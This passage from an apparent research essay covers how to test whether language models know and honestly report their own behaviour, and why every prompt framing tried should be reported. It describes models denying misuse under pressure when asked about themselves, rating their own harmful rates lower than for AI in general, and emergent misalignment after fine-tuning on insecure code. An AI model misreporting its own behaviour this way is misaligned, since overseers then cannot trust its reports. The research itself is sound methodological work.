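A few framings did work on individual models. When asked formally about misuse under pressure, Llama 4 Maverick denied everything. When the researchers used slang and added that models do this all the time, its answers correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The same prompt did not help with the other models. The overall null result is therefore compatible with an elicitation failure in a particular model, and finding out about one model requires testing that model.

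Sycophancy is a partial exception of another kind. Some models rated themselves as firm in exactly the subjects where they gave way, so their answers were informative but reversed. When the researchers used some subjects to decide whether to flip a model's answers in the others, the correlation for one forced-choice method rose from 0.23 to 0.35. Direct self-reports did not improve. The generic question also improved slightly, so some of the recovered information may not be about the model itself.

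The generic question, which asks about AI agents in general, also works as a partial positive control. It has the same format as the question about the model itself, and the models' answers to it tracked behaviour to some extent, so they could understand the task and estimate a rate. But it doesn't test whether a model is willing to report its own misbehaviour, because an answer about AI agents in general doesn't incriminate the model. On the evaluation of misuse under pressure, the models gave graded answers to the generic question but flatly denied the behaviour when asked about themselves.

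Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict how often they would answer "yes" to groups of questions. They scored the predictions on yes-bias, which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when "yes" is the affirming answer than when "no" is. On new groups of questions, the fine-tuned models' predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.95 with their re-measured behaviour, so asking about rates can detect this kind of knowledge. But two of the models had already reached 0.76 before fine-tuning. The paper treats yes-bias as specific to each model, which would mean that these two already knew something about themselves. It doesn't report how well other models predicted the same biases, so an explanation that doesn't involve self-knowledge remains possible.

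Training a model to predict single replies barely improved its reports of its general tendencies. After training like that of Binder and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted properties of its next reply 73.6% of the time, up from 45.8%, while the correlation for its direct self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A model's failure to describe its habits is therefore poor evidence about whether it can predict a particular answer, and presumably about whether it can recognise its own text.

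Before scoring the final test, the researchers set an equivalence margin of 0.05 for comparing questions about "you" with questions about "AI agents in general". The difference was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to +0.03, so asking the model about itself is unlikely to help by as much as 0.05. The result doesn't show full equivalence, because the generic question could be better by up to 0.10. The evidence that large models know themselves no better than small ones is weaker, because that difference was +0.02 with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17.

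Together, the checks rule out noise and vague questions fairly well, at least in the evaluations with a short exchange. In longer agent tasks, the models saw only the opening situation and may have failed because nobody could foresee the rest. Otherwise, the models failed either to access the information, which would be missing self-knowledge, or to report it, which would be an elicitation failure. The paper acknowledges that it can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. Its other stated limits include the use of public evaluations, low reasoning effort, and questions that require a single number when the honest answer may be "it depends".

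### When fine-tuning pushes recognition to chance

Failing a recognition test seems more promising as evidence of absence when the model used to pass it, because something must have changed. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on such data, then showed each model a news article with two summaries, its own and one by Claude, and asked "Which summary did you write?"

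Accuracy fell to near 50% for every combination of model and dataset except one, Seed trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Tagade and colleagues interpret the drop as damage to the model's sense of its own character. They also asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, and most of the retrained models gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer.

The models may have lost self-knowledge, or they may have kept it and lost the ability to answer this question. Several controls could help to separate these possibilities:

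| Other explanation for the drop | Control | Did the paper run it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model got worse at handling summaries in general | An unrelated task on summaries | Yes, word counting with Qwen |
| It can't choose between "1" and "2", or always picks one | A same-format question with an obvious answer, and accuracy for each order | No, it reports overall accuracy only |
| Its taste changed, and it had been picking the summary it preferred | "Which summary is better?" before and after | No |
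| Any fine-tuning would have the same effect | Recognition after harmless fine-tuning | No, it used harmless data to compare misalignment |
| Its writing changed, so the test no longer shows its own style | Fresh test summaries from the retrained model, and a classifier | Fresh summaries for its recognition training, but it doesn't specify the source of the test summaries |
| This question stopped working but others would not | Other recognition and prediction framings | Only "Who are you?" |

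The word-counting task is the most useful of these. Qwen became much worse at it after training on unpopular preferences and slightly worse after training on risky financial advice, but better after training on bad medical advice. Its self-recognition fell to near chance in all three cases. A general decline in handling summaries therefore can't explain the drop in the medical case. But counting the words in one summary doesn't require choosing between two, so a model that had begun to answer "1" every time could still count well.

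After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 no longer recognised its own summaries, but it still usually named its developer when asked who it was. It had evidently not lost all ability to answer questions about itself. However, knowing the name "GPT" is different from knowing how GPT writes, and the two tests also used different answer formats.

A change in preferences is also worth testing as an explanation for failure, because earlier work found that preference accounts for most of the variation in recognition scores. One of the datasets trains models to hold unusual aesthetic preferences, and a model that used to succeed by choosing the summary it liked could fail once its preferences changed. Seed, the exception, is some evidence against this explanation, since it could still recognize its own output after that training.

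Tagade and colleagues also trained models on the recognition question with random labels, so that the "correct" summary had nothing to do with who wrote it. They found that this made misalignment worse in Qwen and Seed, and take this as evidence that confusion about identity plays a causal role. It is unclear, however, whether the training removed self-knowledge. Random labels teach a model that authorship is irrelevant to the answer, so even a model that still knew its own style perfectly would learn not to use that knowledge on this question. Testing the same models with a self-prediction question, which was not part of the random-label training, would help show whether they had lost the knowledge.

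## Reporting every framing that was tried

A closed list of framings makes a conclusion more reliable only if readers see the results for the whole list. Suppose a researcher tries eight framings on one model and publishes one of them. A researcher who expects self-knowledge may publish the framing that worked and treat the other seven as pilot attempts, while one who doubts it may publish a framing that failed. Either could describe the published experiment accurately and still mislead readers about what the model can do.

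### What selection does to eight framings

If a model has no self-knowledge and the eight tests are independent, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one framing appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. On 100 two-choice trials, a guessing model's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of eight such scores averages about 57%. If only that score were published, it would look like a weak ability.

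Now suppose a model does have the ability, and each framing independently detects it 40% of the time. A single framing misses it 60% of the time, but all eight miss it only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of the time. Eight failures would therefore be strong evidence that the ability is absent. But the chance that at least one of the eight fails is more than 99.9%, so an author who wants to publish a failure will almost always have one available, even though the ability is real.

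The table shows how these figures change when framings share texts or obstacles, assuming normally distributed results and the same correlation between every pair of framings.

| Correlation between framings | At least one false positive, no real ability | Average best score of a guessing model | All eight miss a real ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 57.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 55.0% | 18% |
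| 0.9 | 11% | 52.3% | 42% |
| 1 | 5% | 50.0% | 60% |

When results are correlated across framings, a lucky success is less likely, but eight failures are also much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. At a correlation of 0.5, all eight framings fail to detect a real ability about ten times as often as they would if they were independent.

The simplest protection against false positives is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With eight framings and 100 trials each, a model needs 63 correct answers instead of 59. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%, but it lowers a framing's chance of detecting the ability from 40% to 13%. Even if the framings are independent, the chance that all eight miss it rises from 1.7% to 32%. A researcher who corrects for eight tests therefore can't also cite the 1.7% figure as evidence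 that the ability is absent.

### Where the remedies come from

Psychologists studied this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how easily undisclosed choices can produce support for a false claim. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control tune. After adjusting for the students' fathers' ages, they found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference.

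They also simulated common analysis choices on data with no real effect. Testing two measures correlated at 0.5, plus their average, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Three independent tests would have raised it to 14%, so correlation limited the increase here too. Running three experimental conditions and reporting whichever comparison was significant raised the rate to 12.6%, and combining four such kinds of flexibility raised it to 60.7%.

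One of their remedies is to report every experimental condition, including those that failed. They recommend the word "only", as in "one of only three conditions", because it commits the author to a complete list. The equivalent here would be "we tried only these eight framings". If an author left some out, that sentence would be false, but "we tried these eight framings" would still be true.

When researchers disclose the choices they made, readers still don't know what would have happened under other reasonable choices. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed multiverse analysis to address this. The researcher lists the reasonable options at each step of preparing the data, runs the analysis for every combination, and reports all the results.

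"Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis" reanalyzes two studies by Durante and colleagues, who had reported that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. Testing this requires deciding which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single. In the first study, only 7 of 120 combinations of reasonable choices gave a significant result. In the second, 88 of 210 did. A multiverse analysis can also show which choice matters. The result for social attitudes was consistently significant if women dating one partner counted as single, and consistently non-significant if they counted as being in a relationship.

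Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, doesn't replace reporting every framing. Steegen et al. point out that a preregistered analysis is still one combination of choices, and its result might not hold under others. A researcher who preregisters "Did you write this?" can't later switch to a question that happens to give a more favorable result, but the original question may still be a poor test of self-recognition.

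Their multiverse reuses the same answers from the same people, but a new framing changes the question, so it requires new answers. Short et al. (2026), a recent guide to multiverse analysis, includes data-collection choices among those that researchers make without a strong theoretical reason. Testing eight framings on people could mean recruiting eight groups. A language model can answer each framing in a fresh session, so cost is seldom a good excuse for testing only one.

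Specification curve analysis, by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, adds an overall test. HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis* describes three steps:

1. Identify the analyses that are justified by theory, statistically valid and not redundant.
2. Run all of them and plot the results.
3. Test whether the results as a whole are inconsistent with there being no effect.

According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, the method differs from a multiverse analysis mainly in how it displays results and in this use of statistical inference.

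The overall test of the framings could shuffle authorship. For each pair of texts, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "own" and "other", applies the same swap to every framing, and recalculates the eight scores and their median. Repeating this thousands of times shows how high the median would get if the answers had nothing to do with authorship. Because every framing gets the same swaps, the test accounts for the correlation between their scores.

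A single test on the average of the eight scores can be much more sensitive than eight separate tests. In the example where each framing detects the ability 40% of the time, the single test would detect it 99% of the time if the framings were independent, and 58% of the time if their correlation were 0.5. The single test is less suitable when only one framing works, because averaging dilutes that framing's score with seven chance-level scores.

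### How much prompts change results

Recent work on prompt sensitivity gives some idea of how much choosing which framings to report could distort results. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested ten models that handle both images and text, using 61 prompt types on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Small changes in wording or structure shifted accuracy by up to 15%. They also note that published scores often come from carefully selected prompts. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which paraphrasing the instructions changed models' rankings as well as their scores, and in which larger models were not always more robust.

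Some of this sensitivity comes from scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid answer matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, and to scoring by the probability of a fixed answer. A gap between two framings may therefore disappear under better scoring. This finding doesn't contradict the *Promptception* results, since the two studies used different models and tasks.

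Probability-based scoring was one of the two causes, so the finding also bears on the advice to compare a model's probability of "yes" for its own texts and for others'. On an ordinary benchmark, the model may spread its probability over several wordings of the right answer, while the scorer counts only one. When a researcher compares two texts under the same question, this undercounting affects both and should mostly cancel. It's still worth publishing the final answers alongside the probabilities so that readers can check whether it does.

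A prompt can also change how a model reaches an answer without changing the answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured this in 50 open models with five templates per question by comparing how combinations of words in the input influenced the output. The measure broadly agreed with the consistency of the models' answers but was finer-grained. A model may therefore use different information under two framings that produce identical scores.

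None of these benchmarks asked models about themselves. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, come closer, with a study of whether 24 models act on the values they claim to hold. They compared two rankings of 16 values such as privacy and truthfulness:

- For the stated ranking, a model says which of two values should take priority.
- For the revealed ranking, it chooses between two actions that serve different values in each of 3,000 dilemmas.

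A high correlation between the rankings means the model's choices fit its claims. The researchers varied whether the model had to pick a side or could also answer "equal" or "it depends". They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings | Are more capable models more consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must pick a side | Must pick a side | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | No clear relation (−0.20) |
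| May answer neutrally | Must pick a side | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | Yes (+0.58) |
| May answer neutrally | May answer neutrally | Near zero or negative for many models | No relation (−0.04) |

An author could use the first row alone to report that Llama 3.1 405B hardly acts on its stated values, or the second row alone to report that it mostly does. Greater capability also appears to help under only one of the three protocols, based on the 16 models for which this was measured.

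The rows also measure somewhat different things. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers about stated preferences were neutral. Dropping them leaves only the comparisons where the model has a clear preference, and clear preferences are the most likely to show in its choices. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave so few decisive answers that their revealed rankings were unreliable. The low correlations in the third row are therefore weak evidence that those models act against their stated values.

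When Mahajan and colleagues offered neutral answers, they used five wordings of the stated-preference question and combined the results. This is good practice, but all five wordings offered the same four answers. A study that varied only the wording would not have shown what happened when the answer options changed.

### A procedure, and a study that followed one

A researcher testing several framings could work as follows:

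1. Write down the framings, the controls, the main comparison and the number of texts before collecting any answers. Give the obstacle that each framing is supposed to remove.
2. Divide the writing prompts into a tuning set and a test set, so that no prompt contributes texts to both.
3. Adjust the wording on the tuning set only, then freeze every framing.
4. Run all the frozen framings on the test set once, including those that did badly in tuning, and correct for multiple tests.
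5. Publish the exact prompts, including any system prompt and examples, with the model version, settings, dates and every answer.
6. Report anything added after opening the test set, but label it as exploratory.

Fixing the number of texts matters because extra answers are easy to collect, so it is tempting to continue until the result is significant. In one simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher started with ten observations per condition, tested for significance after each new one, and stopped when the result was significant or the count reached 50. This produced a false positive 22% of the time.

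*Strangers to Themselves*, the study of whether models can predict their own behaviour, followed most of this procedure. Its authors chose each method's settings on a tuning set. Then they wrote down what they expected on the test set, with numerical limits, and the weaker claim they would make if an expectation failed. They scored the test set once. Of 13 expected outcomes, nine held, one held in part and three did not:

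- On the tuning set, models' answers had fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by 0.21 for misuse under pressure and 0.17 for knowledge. On the test set, the differences were −0.11 and +0.03.
- Another method predicted a model's behaviour by running it on invented scenarios. Showing the real test items to the model that invented them had improved the predictions by 0.22 on the tuning set, but changed them by −0.01 on the test set.
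- The authors had expected to rule out a meaningful advantage in self-knowledge for larger models, but the interval was too wide.

The first failure matters most for self-knowledge. If the authors had published only the tuning results, models would have seemed to know themselves unusually well in the areas those two evaluations cover.

They also measured how much choosing settings after the fact could have improved their results. Their basic self-report question had only two versions, one of which asked the model to say how it would really act, not what the researcher might want to hear. Picking the better version for each model and evaluation in hindsight raised the correlation with behaviour by 0.07 on average, and by 0.28 in one case. The question's average correlation on the test set was only 0.04, so even a choice between two prompts could have changed the published result a lot.

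The evidence that a slang prompt made Llama 4 Maverick more candid also looks weaker because the prompt was the best of at least six styles that the authors tried on that model. Its correlation of 0.47 rested on 23 conditions. By a standard test, one prompt would produce a correlation that large by chance about 2% of the time, and at least one of six prompts would do so up to 14% of the time. The result held up when the authors asked again about the same 23 conditions, but those conditions may happen to suit the prompt, so testing new ones would be a better check.

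One of the paper's more striking findings is that, when a high rate would be harmful, models put their own rate about 15 points lower than the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The paper labels this comparison as a later addition, made only after the test set was opened, and calls it descriptive. It also discloses an early pilot on one of the nine evaluations, which the researchers left out when checking their 13 expectations. Readers can recalculate the results from the published code and answers, but asking the same questions later may give different answers because companies change the models they host.

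### A filled-in results table

In this invented study, a researcher lists eight framings and three controls, tunes the wording on 100 pairs of texts and tests on another 400. The *p* value is the chance that a model that guesses would score at least as high as the tested model. The researcher corrects these values with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of the eight by eight, the next by seven and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni, including when tests are correlated, but misses fewer real effects.

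| Question | Status | Tuning set | Test set | *p* | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which did you write? | Listed | 54% | 52.0% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Which did you write? (with three worked examples) | Listed | 61% | 55.5% | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| Which did you write? (with written reasoning) | Listed | 57% | 53.5% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Did you write this? (one text at a time, comparing probabilities of "yes") | Listed | 49% | 51.0% | 0.36 | 0.73 |
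| Which would you write? | Listed | 63% | 58.5% | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| Which would you write? (with written reasoning) | Listed | 60% | 57.0% | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Which did [the model's name] write? | Listed | 52% | 49.5% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Which sounds like you? | Listed | 58% | 54.0% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Which would a capable AI assistant write? | Control | 52% | 51.5% | – | – |
| Which is better? | Control | 51% | 50.5% | – | – |
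| Which did you write? (with a fact that identifies the text) | Positive control | 98% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Which would you write if asked again tomorrow? | Added after testing | – | 56.0% | 0.009 | Exploratory |

An author could publish only the first row as evidence that the model doesn't know its own writing, or only the fifth as evidence that it does. The whole table shows that, after correction, the model beats guessing on both self-prediction questions but on none of the recognition questions. The recognition question with worked examples would have looked like a success if the author had reported it alone.

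The framing that scored highest in tuning, at 63%, scored 58.5% on new texts. The highest score is usually partly luck, so the tuning scores shouldn't count as evidence.

The researcher had also planned to compare the framing with the best tuning score, the self-prediction question, against the generic question. On the test set, the model was right only with the self-prediction question on 104 pairs and only with the generic question on 76. McNemar's test gives 28² / 180 = 4.4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. This is weak evidence that the model uses information about itself when asked what it would write, and the test needs to be repeated with new texts.

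The researcher wrote the question in the last row after seeing which framings worked, and readers can't know how many other late ideas failed. The result would look convincing in a paper of its own, but the question belongs on the list of framings to test in the next study.

### What full reporting cannot fix

A complete table of results can still mislead if the framings tried were too similar. If all eight framings require a one-letter answer, and the model does badly whenever it has to answer that way, an honest report will list eight failures and still support the wrong conclusion. The five wordings in *Mind the Gap* look varied, but the most important choice is the same in all of them.

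Long lists can also make weak evidence look strong, because near-duplicates take up as many rows as framings that test something new. When a researcher averages *k* framings with the same correlation *r* between every two of them, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, eight framings are worth about 1.1. If the researcher publishes the answer to every pair, readers can check for this themselves. In the invented study, suppose the two self-prediction questions led the model to choose the same text in 350 of the 400 pairs. They would then be closer to one success than to two.

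Averaging the framings brings a different problem, because it can hide a strong result from one of them. The eight listed scores average 53.9%, but so would seven framings at 50% and one at 81%, which would suggest a strong ability that only one question brings out. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the *p* values as a first step when all the options seem plausible. They describe the average as the *p* value of a hypothetical preregistered study that picks one of the options at random. For the invented study, the average is 0.17, which would hide the clear result for self-prediction. The average is not much help if most of the framings share an obstacle, because it then mainly reflects that obstacle.

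Whether to average results across framings depends on the claim. One framing is enough to show that a model has usable self-knowledge if its result holds after correction for the number of framings tried, exceeds its controls and replicates on new texts. The average is more informative about how reliably the model will answer ordinary users, who may phrase the question in any of these ways.
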